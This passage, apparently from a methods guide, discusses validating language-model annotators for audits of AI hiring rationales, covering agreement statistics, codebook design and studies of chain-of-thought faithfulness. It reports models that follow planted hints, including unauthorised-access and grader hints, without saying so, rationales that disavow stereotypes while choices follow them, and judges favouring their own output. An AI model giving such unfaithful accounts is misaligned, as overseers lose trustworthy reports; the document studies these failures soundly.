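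Editing some rationales and labeling them again can reveal such a fault. Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, suggests checking that a label stays the same after an irrelevant change of wording and changes when the relevant evidence does. In this example, adding "she is patient" to a rationale should trigger the personality label and adding "she is certified to drive a forklift" should not, but under the faulty codebook both would. Karjus notes, however, that failures on deliberately hard cases don't show how often the weakness affects the real data.

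### The alternative annotator test

Auditors who have reference labels still need to decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that no fixed score can settle this, since people also disagree. Their test compares the model with individual human coders:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. The model labels it as well.
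2. The auditor leaves out one person. For each item, the auditor calculates what share of the remaining people the model agrees with, and what share the left-out person agrees with.
3. The auditor counts the items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out person, and those on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. The auditor subtracts a cost allowance from the person's share of items, because human labels cost more. The model wins against that person if its own share is higher than the reduced figure by a statistically significant margin.
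5. The auditor repeats this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The *winning rate* is the share of people the model wins against, and the model passes if this is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

Suppose three trained students label 100 rationales, and the model and the first student are each compared with the other two. The model matches them better on 5 rationales, the first student matches them better on 10, and the remaining 85 are ties. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.90 and the student scores 0.95. With an allowance of 0.15, the model only has to beat 0.80, and it wins by a significant margin. With an allowance of 0.1, it would have to beat 0.85, and the margin would not be significant. A model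 can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was a dataset in which experts compared conversations with AI models, the one closest to the usual work of an AI judge. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Success also varied within a single dataset, which is a more lasting finding. When the models assessed AI-written emotional support for queer young people, all of them did well on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects. An auditor should therefore run the test separately for each category in the codebook.

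The test is least reliable when annotators disagree with each other. Inconsistent labels make it hard to tell whether the model or the left-out annotator is closer to the rest, so even a good model is unlikely to pass. Poor annotators can also make the test too easy, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose them deliberately to help the model pass. They advise researchers to report how well annotators agree and, when agreement is low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and label more items.

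A model can also pass the test without finding any cases of a rare category. Suppose each of three coders tags 5 of 100 rationales as citing gender, and a model never uses the tag. The model can disagree with any one coder on at most five rationales, so its share is at most 0.05 below the coder's, and it passes at all three suggested allowances.

Something similar happened when the models rated AI-written summaries for consistency. People had given the top score 89% of the time. Mistral was the only model to give it nearly as often and the only one to pass the test, yet its ratings had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's over the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for unbalanced labels, which seems essential for an audit that looks for rare appeals to gender.

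The standard test also favours majority opinion. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model scores highest by always choosing the label most human coders chose. If two coders overlook indirect appeals to gender and the third notices them, a model that also notices them will score lower than one that overlooks them. This matters for audits of bias, because the person who recognises an offensive remark is often from the group it concerns. They propose a variant of the test that gives minority opinions more weight.

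### What matching labels can hide

A good score on a broad distinction can hide the loss of finer ones. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, provide an unusually direct example because they replaced a model annotator with a person. They studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that often accepted a false claim when a question took it for granted. They had Minerva retry 25 questions it had answered wrongly, once with the signal for the false claim removed from its internal activity and once, as a control, with a random signal removed. The annotators labelled answers rather than rationales, and sorted the 50 new answers into five categories: corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded and already correct.

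In the first round, the annotators were a person and a language model. The model used only three of the five categories, never choosing "degraded" or "already correct". Of the two people in the second round, one used four categories and the other used all five. Agreement on the five categories had a kappa of 0.42 in the first round and rose when a person replaced the model, but the paper gives the new figure as 0.54 in one paragraph and 0.45 in the next. The higher figure is probably right, because it also appears in the abstract and a later section, and it fits the reported 68% raw agreement and the final distribution of labels.

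On the simpler question of whether an answer had been corrected, kappa fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Davide and Collovà suggest that the model identified corrections much as the human annotator did, but merged categories that people treated as separate. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because one extra disagreement among 25 answers would produce about the same fall. They also renamed one category after the first round because of misreadings, so the new annotator wasn't the only change. Their main result was the same in both rounds, with 11 of the 25 answers corrected and none in the control. A model like this might therefore be good enough to count corrections but not to describe the other outcomes.

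Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short moral scenarios and give reasons, usually by choosing from fixed categories. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict 88.3% to 88.9% of the time, with kappas of about 0.85. In one scenario, a driver claims to be exempt from paying cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all seven models classified it as morally wrong.

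This difference was common in scenarios about excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of the time), whereas the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The people all had a broadly Central European background, so people from other backgrounds might have chosen differently.

People also differed among themselves. Annotators could select several moral principles for an everyday wrong, and Machidon and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators as the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. Agreement averaged 0.42 between people and 0.35 between people and models, so models disagreed with people only slightly more than people disagreed with one another. Agreement between the strongest models averaged 0.69. An auditor who relied on agreement between models would have considered their choices much more trustworthy than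 the comparison with people suggests.

These models were judging cases rather than labelling another model's reasons, but the same thing can happen in an audit. In the warehouse case, one coder tagged the remark about an all-male team as citing gender, while another might have applied the same label because of the disclaimer alone. The two would disagree about a rationale that contained only a disclaimer. If the validation sample has few such rationales, they will look interchangeable.

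Evidence snippets can reveal the difference. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends them, having found labels hard to assess without them. But a model's choice of snippet is itself only a stated reason for its label.

### Whether human reference labels are necessary

When people disagree so much, it is reasonable to question using their labels as the standard. Almaghout and colleagues compared people and four models at finding errors in translations. On public data for two language pairs, agreement on overall quality was well below 0.667, both among people and between people and models. For minor errors, the passages marked by two people overlapped with an F1 score of 0.33, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for a person and a model. The low agreement among people therefore didn't make the models a better standard.

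Low agreement can also come from gaps in the codebook, as in the warehouse case. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* attributes some of the disagreement it found to its own guidelines, which didn't say whether to include implicit evaluations. Removing the human annotators would only hide such gaps. The study still calls for a high-quality benchmark for checking models' labels.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) proposes a way to check a model's labels without using human labels. Hansen argues that people are subjective and inattentive, that their standards change as they work, and that crowd workers may be using language models themselves. The proposed method tests whether a model can recreate a text's character from its label. For example, a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as negative, then writes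 100 new passages of the same kind with a negative tone. The label passes if the original resembles the new passages about as closely as they resemble one another. A separate model measures the resemblance by converting each text into numbers that represent its meaning.

Two further checks guard against circular reasoning. When the model labels passages it has written, at least 90% must get the label it was told to express. Passages written for different labels must also be clearly distinguishable. The first check exposed a weakness when Hansen used a five-step sentiment scale. In two tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled only 5% and 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative as "mostly negative". As in the Minerva study, the broad distinction was much easier than the fine one.

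Hansen then compared the method with human labels on two samples of 100 sentences from financial news. Where the human coders had all agreed, 82% of Claude's labels passed Hansen's test and 92% matched the human label. Where the coders had often disagreed, the figures were 68% and 65%. Some labels passed the test even though the coders had labeled the sentences neutral. Hansen argues that the coders missed information that could affect share prices. That may be true in some cases, but passing the test can't show it, because the test only compares the model's reading with its own writing.

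Hansen acknowledges that the method would miss errors that cancel out. For example, a model might label positive texts negative and negative texts positive, and make the same swap when writing. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, and for sentiment it surely is. But errors can also cancel out if a model consistently uses a category in a sense the auditor didn't intend. Suppose the auditor means "personality" to cover only temperament, but the model also applies it to social skills needed for the job. The model would tag Maria Jensen's "collaborative style" as personality and, when told to write rationales about personality, would write about collaborative styles, so the wrong label could pass every check.

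The method also works only for texts that a model will write. Hansen notes that a model may recognise hate speech but refuse to produce it. A model might also refuse to write a rationale that rejects a candidate for being a woman, which is the kind of text a bias audit is meant to detect.

Adding more models doesn't replace an outside check, since models from different providers can make the same errors. Karjus argues that human consensus is a collection of judgments, not direct access to the truth, and that a study is "not inherently invalid" if it never checks its labels against an outside source. Its conclusions are less well established, much like those from a dataset labelled by a single expert. Karjus adds that the people who make the reference labels should be able to make the kind of judgment the labels are meant to represent.

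The argument for human labels is strong in audits of bias, because whether a sentence treats a candidate's sex as a reason depends partly on how an applicant, an employer or a court would understand it, and a model's consistency with itself doesn't show that. The reference coders therefore need to know the setting and include people likely to notice remarks about the groups concerned. If they still disagree after the auditor has clarified the codebook, the auditor should report the disagreement. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using model annotators when experts' disagreement about a category is meaningful rather than noise.

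The human sample must also contain enough examples of the category. If 5% of rationales cite gender, a random sample of 100 will include only about five, and a single missed case will lower the annotator's measured *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it finds, from 100% to 80%. Karjus describes a method for sampling rare material that would help here. The auditor selects extra rationales that seem likely to belong to the category, but gives every other rationale a known chance of selection. Weighting the results to account for those chances makes the sample represent the whole set, including rationales in which neither a keyword search nor the annotator model found signs of gender. An auditor can also use the sample to correct the comparison between groups if it includes enough rationales from each.

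## Whether a label records mention, endorsement or dependence

Coders can apply the same label for different reasons when the instruction behind it is ambiguous. "Tag rationales that cite gender" could cover every rationale that refers to gender, only those that approve of some view about men or women, or only those that give gender as a reason for the decision. An auditor who doesn't choose between these readings leaves the choice to the annotator model, and the counts can differ greatly. A label can record:

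- *Mention*: the rationale refers to the factor, for whatever purpose.
- *Endorsement*: the rationale approves of a view about the factor, for example that women are more careful than men.
- *Dependence*: the rationale presents the decision as resting on the factor.

Dependence in this sense is a property of the text. Labels can't show whether the factor changed the decision, which is a question of faithfulness.

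Endorsement and dependence both require at least an indirect mention, but either can occur without the other. In the invented sentences below, a model has compared a man and a woman for the warehouse job.

| Sentence in the rationale | Mention of sex | Endorsement | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I did not consider her gender." | Yes | No | No |
| "Some people say women can't run a warehouse, but her record proves them wrong." | Yes | No | No |
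| "She chairs a network for women in logistics." | Yes | No | Unclear |
| "Women are more careful with stock, but she lacks the certificate, so I chose him." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The client will only deal with a man, so I chose him." | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model rejects a woman because of her sex without expressing any view about women. A label that records only endorsement would miss this case, which is the clearest example of discrimination in the table.

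### Denials, quotations and passing references

"I did not consider her gender" mentions gender, so a word list would tag it. If the auditor then reported the tags as appeals to gender, the model's denials would count as evidence against it. Ignoring the denials would lose information, though. If a model adds one to 30% of its rationales about women and 5% of those about men, it is writing about the two groups differently, which an auditor would want to know. A separate label for denials keeps them out of the other counts without discarding them.

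An annotator model may also mishandle the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested whether models favour the right answer over a wrong one when the prompt contains a negation. The models did poorly, even though the negation consistently shifted their preferences. An annotator with this weakness might still apply a gender label to a statement that denies relying on gender, even if the denial made the label less likely. This is a reason to include denials in the validation sample, but the study didn't test labelling, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the error rate.

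When a reason quotes a stereotype, the labeler has to tell what philosophers call use from mention. Someone who writes "women can't lead" uses the words to make a claim, while someone who writes "the belief that women can't lead is outdated" only mentions them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on hateful statements and on replies that quoted the hateful language to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for hateful use, and it made the same mistake 23% of the time on similar pairs about misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

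GPT-4 is now several generations old, and people wrote these texts, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would label AI rationales. But the same kind of error would distort a bias audit by making a model that brings up stereotypes to reject them look more biased than one that never discusses them.

A passing reference is harder to label because the text may not show why the model included it. The model may mention the network for women in logistics as evidence of leadership, in which case the candidate's sex is incidental, or because it counts her being a woman in her favour. Arcuschin and colleagues use a rule that repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. The rule works for a bare summary of a résumé, but it's unclear how to apply it when the model lists the network under "strengths".

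A good overall score can hide problems with ambiguous cases. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used an annotator model to label explanations that models gave after researchers had inserted hints into their reasoning. One label, "evasive", was for explanations too vague to give a clear cause. The annotator matched the majority of three human coders on 93.6% of 500 explanations. The most common disagreements were over weak, indirect references, such as a model saying it had "some concerns" about including something. Some people thought these remarks disclosed the hint, and others found them evasive.

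### Prompts that ask for dependence

Studies of faithfulness have had to define dependence carefully. Researchers often add a cue to a question, such as a professor's suggested answer, and check whether the model's reasoning states that the model followed it. The annotator prompt in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) requires the response to make clear that the cue caused the answer. The annotator must also quote up to ten passages as evidence.

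*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a similar prompt with worked examples. A response counts if it says the professor suggested B, "which is why I will finally choose B". In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), the cue is an answer hidden in a question's metadata. One of the worked examples is a response that only reports what the metadata contains, and its correct label is "No".

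*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) similarly requires the reasoning to state a commitment to act on a preference, not just acknowledge it. Two judges agreed on this label with an AC1 of 0.751. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it is usually higher than kappa when one label is much more common than the other.

That study also had one annotator label the reasoning without seeing the answer, and another label the answer without seeing the reasoning. Bias audits could take the same precaution, because an annotator that knows the model chose the woman may be more inclined to read a passing remark about her sex as the reason. But hiding the decision helps only if the rationale doesn't reveal it, and most hiring rationales name the chosen candidate.

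### Three classifiers on the same reasoning traces

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of labelling the same AI reasoning. The traces come from an experiment that Young's companion paper *Lie to Me* (2026) describes in more detail. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint in the comparison were:

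- a Stanford professor's opinion
- the model's own supposed earlier answer
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a note about what the automated grader expected
- an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access

In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The three classifiers then judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

- A set of word patterns, such as "professor suggests", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces.
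- A pipeline that used those patterns first, and sent the traces they missed to a panel of three language models, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that judged every trace, found one in 69.7%.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet varied greatly by hint. The table shows how many traces each labeled as acknowledging the hint.

| Hint | Both accepted | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Neither | Kappa |
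|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised access | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 |

The kappa of 0.06 for the professor's opinion, which means almost no agreement beyond chance, follows from the four counts in that row. The pipeline and Sonnet gave the same label to 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 traces, or 56.5%. The pipeline accepted 1,978 traces (97.2%) and Sonnet 1,097 (53.9%). If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 53.7% of the traces. Kappa is therefore:

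κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

The pipeline rejected only 56 traces, and Sonnet, which applied a stricter standard, rejected 54 of them, so the two classifiers had something in common despite the low kappa. Given how many traces each classifier accepted, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, even if every trace Sonnet accepted had also passed the pipeline. AC1 would be 0.31 on the same counts, so the AC1 of 0.751 in the study of preference cues isn't comparable with Young's kappas.

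Young illustrates the difference with a trace in which the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then writes that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The patterns accept the trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet rejects it because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible. The model gave a different answer without the professor's suggestion, but the trace doesn't present the suggestion as a reason for choosing B.

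Metadata was the only hint for which Sonnet accepted more traces than the pipeline did. In Young's example, a model's output states that an answer fits "the expected format". No pattern matches those words, but Sonnet classified them as an indirect reference to the metadata. There are no human labels to check whether that classification was correct.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the annotator model

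Young attributes the disagreement to different criteria, with the patterns detecting mention and Sonnet judging dependence. This seems largely right for the professor's opinion, because the patterns alone accepted 96.8% of those traces and so must account for nearly all of the 883 that only the pipeline accepted. But the classifiers also differ in other ways, which the appendix to *Lie to Me* describes.

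The panel and Sonnet received the same prompt, which instructs the annotator to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing" and to answer no if the reasoning mentions the hint only to dismiss it, question it or verify it independently. But the panel saw only the traces that matched no pattern, so the pipeline applies one criterion to traces that match a pattern and another to the rest. For example, the pipeline accepts a trace containing "the professor suggested B, but I checked it myself", but a trace that expresses the same thought without any of the listed phrases goes to the panel, which should reject it.

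Some patterns aren't reliable signs of acknowledgement either. One pattern for unauthorised access matches "should not use this information", so a model that rejects the hint is counted as admitting that the hint influenced it. A pattern for the earlier-answer hint matches "change my answer", which a model could write after catching an arithmetic mistake. The words "Stanford professor" count as acknowledgement on their own, so a trace that only restates the question can be counted too.

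The annotators also read different amounts of text. Young cut each trace to 4,000 characters for the panel and to 8,000 for Sonnet, keeping the beginning and the end in Sonnet's version. The median trace from the wordiest model was 3,818 tokens, or about 15,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. An annotator could miss an acknowledgement that was in the part Young removed.

The rates for the patterns alone are also inconsistent. The overall rate is 74.4%, but the average of the rates for the five hints, weighted by number of traces, is about 82%. The panel added about eight percentage points to the pipeline's rate if the overall figure is right, but less than one if the figures for the hints are right.

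No one checked any of the three classifiers against human labels, so the study can't show which was most accurate on either criterion. It also can't show how much the choice of annotator model affected the results, because method, criterion and length of text changed along with the model. To isolate that effect, Young would have to give every annotator all 10,276 traces at the same length, with the same prompt. The study does show that papers can report very different rates under the same name.

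The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the audited models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there were only 12 models. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

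Qwen's fall also shows how much an overall rate depends on the mix of hints. Sonnet labelled 96.4% of Qwen's traces as acknowledging the hint when it concerned the grader, but only 24.2% when it was the professor's opinion. A model's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on which hints changed its answers most often.

Young recommends reporting a range across classifiers, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. That is better than a single unexplained number, but a range suggests uncertainty about one quantity. If one classifier measures mention and another measures dependence, an auditor can report the two results separately, so that readers can see how often a hint appears in the reasoning and how often it appears as a reason.

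The label must also specify which text it covers. In a further analysis for *Lie to Me*, Young searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing in their answers what they had recognised in their reasoning. However, every model was instructed to give its final answer as a single letter, and a model that gave only the letter could not mention the hint there. The gap may therefore partly reflect how closely each model followed the instructions.

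### Stereotyped choices with disapproving rationales

A model can also make a choice that fits a stereotype and then reject that stereotype in its rationale. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) recorded choices and rationales separately. Their audit was built on 200 statements about social stereotypes and covered eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Most of the audit examined how the wording of the question affects the models' choices, and needed no labels for the rationales. The models gave 641,600 responses to 401 prompt templates, which varied the task, the tone, the role assigned to the model and the person to whom the prompt attributed the stereotype. Even when five equivalent wordings were used to ask whether the model agreed with a statement, the answer changed at least once in 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Much of this variation was random.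 On a subset, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests.

Changing the task had more serious consequences. When Gan and colleagues put the same statements into the formats of four existing bias tests, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. With 200 responses per model, using a single template gave a bias score that differed by an average of 10.6 percentage points from the score for the full set of 360 templates with comparable choices. Spreading the responses at random over those templates reduced the error to 1.9 points.

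To compare choices with rationales, Gan and colleagues collected 1,000 responses from each of the eight models across the four test formats. Every response had to contain a choice and a rationale in separate fields. Three annotator models, Qwen Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, labelled each rationale as endorsement, qualified endorsement, neutral analysis, denial or refusal. Gan and colleagues reduced these labels to two, counting both kinds of endorsement as evidence of bias and the other three as no evidence, and took the majority label from the three annotators.

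Of the 8,000 responses, 7,959 had a usable choice and a usable rationale label. The two disagreed in 2,723 of them, or 34.2%.

| | Rationale endorses the stereotype | Rationale does not |
|---|---|---|
| Choice fits the stereotype | 2,409 (30.3%) | 2,483 (31.2%) |
| Choice does not fit it | 240 (3.0%) | 2,827 (35.5%) |

When the choice and the rationale disagreed, the choice usually fit the stereotype and the rationale did not endorse it. This was more common than the reverse in all 32 combinations of model and test format. An auditor who counted choices would have found evidence of bias in 61% of the responses, while one who counted rationales would have found it in 33%.

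In one example of the common pattern, a prompt asked GPT-OSS 20B to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology with "man" or "woman". It chose "man", then explained that the sentence was a stereotypical claim reflecting "a common but inaccurate bias". All three annotators labelled the rationale a denial. That is correct if the label records endorsement, but the model also seems to have chosen "man" because of the stereotype. A label that records dependence might therefore mark the same rationale as relying on the stereotype.

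The rarer pattern can come from how the choice is scored. Another prompt asked the same model whether "young" or "elderly" people are too frail to handle real challenges. The source statement was about young people, so choosing "elderly" counted as rejecting the stereotype. The model chose "elderly" and explained that older adults are more likely to be frail, which is a different generalisation about age. All three annotators labelled the explanation an endorsement.

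Gan and colleagues warn against treating the choice and the rationale as two measures of the same thing. The choice is the answer the task requires and need not express agreement, while the rationale label records the attitude in the explanation. The 34.2% is therefore not an error rate for either, and combining the two wouldn't necessarily measure bias more accurately.

A small pilot by Gan and colleagues supports the warning. Three models rejected five stereotypes every time they were asked directly whether they agreed. Given a scenario with two options, they picked the stereotyped one in 14 of 15 cases, but they always rejected the stereotype in follow-up questions. The pilot shows that a model can pick a stereotyped option without saying it agrees with the stereotype. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected the five statements for giving different results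 in the two formats.

Requiring both fields may also have changed the choices. In the cases Gan and colleagues could compare, the choice made in the required format matched the choice made in the original format only 61.2% of the time.

### How well the annotators read the rationales

The 34.2% figure depends on the rationale labels, which were much less reliable on hard cases. Two people independently labelled 80 responses that Gan and colleagues had selected to include many difficult ones. The two labellers agreed on 39 of the 80 rationales when they used all five labels. With the labels reduced to two, they agreed on 54 of the 64 rationales that both could classify.

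After the human annotators resolved their disagreements, the annotator panel's majority matched the final human label on 60 of 79 rationales, or 75.9%. When the panel was unanimous, it matched on 42 of 46, or 91.3%. When the panel was split, its majority matched on only 18 of 33, or 54.5%. These rates don't apply to the whole audit because the sample was deliberately difficult. In a sample of more typical responses, the panel matched the human label on 101 of 109 rationales, or 92.7%.

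The panel was unanimous on only 5,109 of the 8,000 rationales, even though it had only two labels to choose from. Restricting the analysis to unanimous cases lowered the disagreement between choice and rationale from 34.2% to 31.3%, so the main pattern doesn't depend on the split votes. But an auditor interested in individual rationales, or in small differences between groups, would have good reason to have people review the split cases.

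How an auditor combines votes can also change the labels. In 672 cases, the three annotators chose three different labels out of the five. An earlier version of the analysis let one annotator settle these ties. Suppose the votes were endorsement, qualified endorsement and denial, and the deciding annotator had chosen denial. Under that rule, the auditor would record no evidence of bias. If the auditor first reduces each vote to either evidence of bias or no evidence, the count is two to one for evidence of bias. Switching to this rule changed 171 conclusions. All of them must have come from the 672 ties, because both rules give the same answer when two annotators agree on one of the five labels.

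The three annotators were also among the eight audited models, so they may have favoured their own output, a tendency called self-preference. Gan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without letting any model judge its own rationales. When one of the annotators had written the rationale, the researchers kept the case only if the other two agreed. Choice and rationale disagreed in 33.4% of the remaining 7,255 responses.

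The result is reassuring about the overall rate, but it is a weak test of self-preference. Removing a model's vote on its own responses can never reverse a label, because if the other two annotators agree, they were already the majority. It can only exclude responses for which the model's own vote was decisive. Human labels for those 704 responses would show whether the models had judged themselves too leniently.

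### Writing the distinction into a codebook

A codebook can avoid most of these confusions by asking separate yes-or-no questions instead of using one category for "gender". For a hiring audit, the questions might be:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rationale mention a candidate's sex? | It refers to the candidate's sex, directly or indirectly | The only sign is a name, title or pronoun |
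| Does it deny using sex? | It says sex played no part in the choice | It doesn't say whether sex played a part |
| Does it endorse a general view about men or women? | It presents the view as true | It reports, quotes or rejects the view |
| Does it present sex as a reason? | It counts sex for or against a candidate, even at someone else's request | It only repeats a fact from the résumé, or dismisses sex as irrelevant |

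A fifth field should record whether the reason counts for or against the candidate. The labeling rules also have to cover rationales that contradict themselves. The invented rationale for Maria Jensen includes praise for the "different perspective" she would bring to an all-male team, followed by a denial that gender mattered. If indirect appeals to gender count, the labeler should answer yes to both the question about reasons and the question about denial, and neither answer should override the other.

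Borderline cases need their own rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives a template for political texts with rules for "yes", rules for "no" that exclude texts belonging elsewhere, and guidance on tricky cases that the other rules leave ambiguous. For hiring rationales, the tricky cases should include women's networks, parental leave and remarks about the balance of a team. The researchers in the political-text study had to draft codebooks from the published articles, because most of the studies they replicated had not released the originals. An auditor who publishes the full codebook and prompt spares others from having to reconstruct them.

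A published codebook can leave out what its first users knew. *When F1 Is Not Enough* cites a codebook for statements about European Union summits. Trained coders had reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 with it, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Annotator models are in much the same position, since they lack the training the first coders received and any record of how those coders settled their disputes.

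The study traced some annotator errors to two flaws that could easily appear in a codebook for rationales. One was a vague leftover category. In a codebook for reports of political violence, "Other" covered events that were "not easily categorized", and Llama-3.3-70B recognised only 42% of the reports that belonged there. The researchers specified when to use "Other" and tightened the definition of assassination, a neighbouring category. On reports not used in the revision, the model's F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. An auditor should likewise specify what belongs in "other reasons" and not define it only as whatever the other categories exclude.

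The other flaw was that two rules conflicted. In the codebook for summit statements, one rule classed remarks about what Europe "must" do as merely descriptive, while another allowed statements about the future to count as giving credit. The model overused the descriptive category until the researchers reconciled the two rules. A codebook for rationales would have the same problem if one rule counted any reference to sex as an appeal to group membership and another said that denials never count.

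Not every disagreement calls for a new rule. The researchers did not revise one poorly performing category because near-identical reports had received different reference labels, so the problem seemed to be the labels. Some revisions helped only the model they were designed for. One raised Gemma's F1 score for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. An auditor who changes the annotator model therefore has to test the codebook again.

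A model may also rely on a category's familiar name and ignore its definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by attaching definitions to the wrong names, for instance giving the label "rally" the definition of a march. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B's answers matched the original meaning of the names 55.8% of the time and the new definitions only 10.75%. Training the model on labelled examples made it more accurate on the normal task but less likely to follow the new definitions.

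These were small models labelling human-written text, and stronger annotators may follow definitions more closely. Even so, a category whose definition covers any mention of gender should not be called "gender bias". With a plain name such as "mentions sex", the model is less likely to apply some other meaning of bias. Mishra and colleagues also found that models followed the new definitions much more often when labelled examples in the prompt matched them. An auditor who includes examples should therefore choose ones that separate the categories, such as a denial, a rejected stereotype and a client's demand for a man, and relabel them whenever a definition changes.

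Rewording the prompt until the labels look right is a poor substitute for this work. In an experiment reported in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), 20 people revised labelling prompts without reference labels to measure their progress, and only nine had improved their accuracy after at least four rounds. The paper proposes using disagreement between models to choose the cases that experts should settle. The split votes in *BiAxisBias* suggest that this method would find many doubtful labels, but it can't find mistakes that all the models share. On the difficult sample, the panel unanimously mislabelled 4 of 46 rationales, so the experts should also read a random selection of the unanimous cases.

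## Systematic errors of annotator models

An annotator model makes some mistakes at random and others whenever a text has a certain feature, such as a familiar style, a named author or a dialect. Labelling more rationales averages out the random mistakes but not the recurring ones. Most research on recurring mistakes concerns models that score the quality of answers, so it applies to labelling rationales only where the same mechanism could also change a label.

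### Five models scoring one another's rationales

The closest precedent for an audit comes from the payments industry. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain why some kinds of merchant are riskier than others for a payment network. Each model wrote one rationale for each of five risk levels, covering matters such as fraud and refunds, and named three types of merchant as examples. The same five models then scored every set of rationales, including their own, from 0 to 10 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness. They did this once with the models' names shown and once with the names replaced by "Expert 1" to "Expert 5".

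Wang and colleagues defined a judge's bias as its score minus the average of the other four judges' scores. GPT-5.1, for example, gave its own rationales 8.80 when the other judges gave them 9.13, a bias of −0.33. For comparison, 26 payments professionals scored the same rationales without knowing which model had written them.

| Model judging itself | Bias, names shown | Bias, names hidden | Own score minus professionals' score, names shown |
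|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

Hiding the names shrank the bias by 25.8% on average but didn't reverse it for any model. Across all the rationales, the models gave scores 0.46 points higher than the professionals did with names shown and 0.43 points higher with names hidden. Sonar looks almost neutral compared with the other models only because they also gave higher scores than the professionals did.

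These figures mix self-preference with each judge's general strictness. Claude scored GPT-5.1's rationales 0.33 points below the other judges' average, about the same gap as for its own, so it may just be a strict judge. Gemini and Grok scored several other models' rationales generously as well as their own. The study also has only one set of rationales per model, and each model kept the same expert number throughout, so any effect of the number or its place in the list would look like an effect of which model wrote the rationales.

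Each score is meant to be the average of ten runs, but the judge is prompted to do all ten itself and report their mean and spread. If a judge did this in one reply, the reported spread is poor evidence of how stable its scores are.

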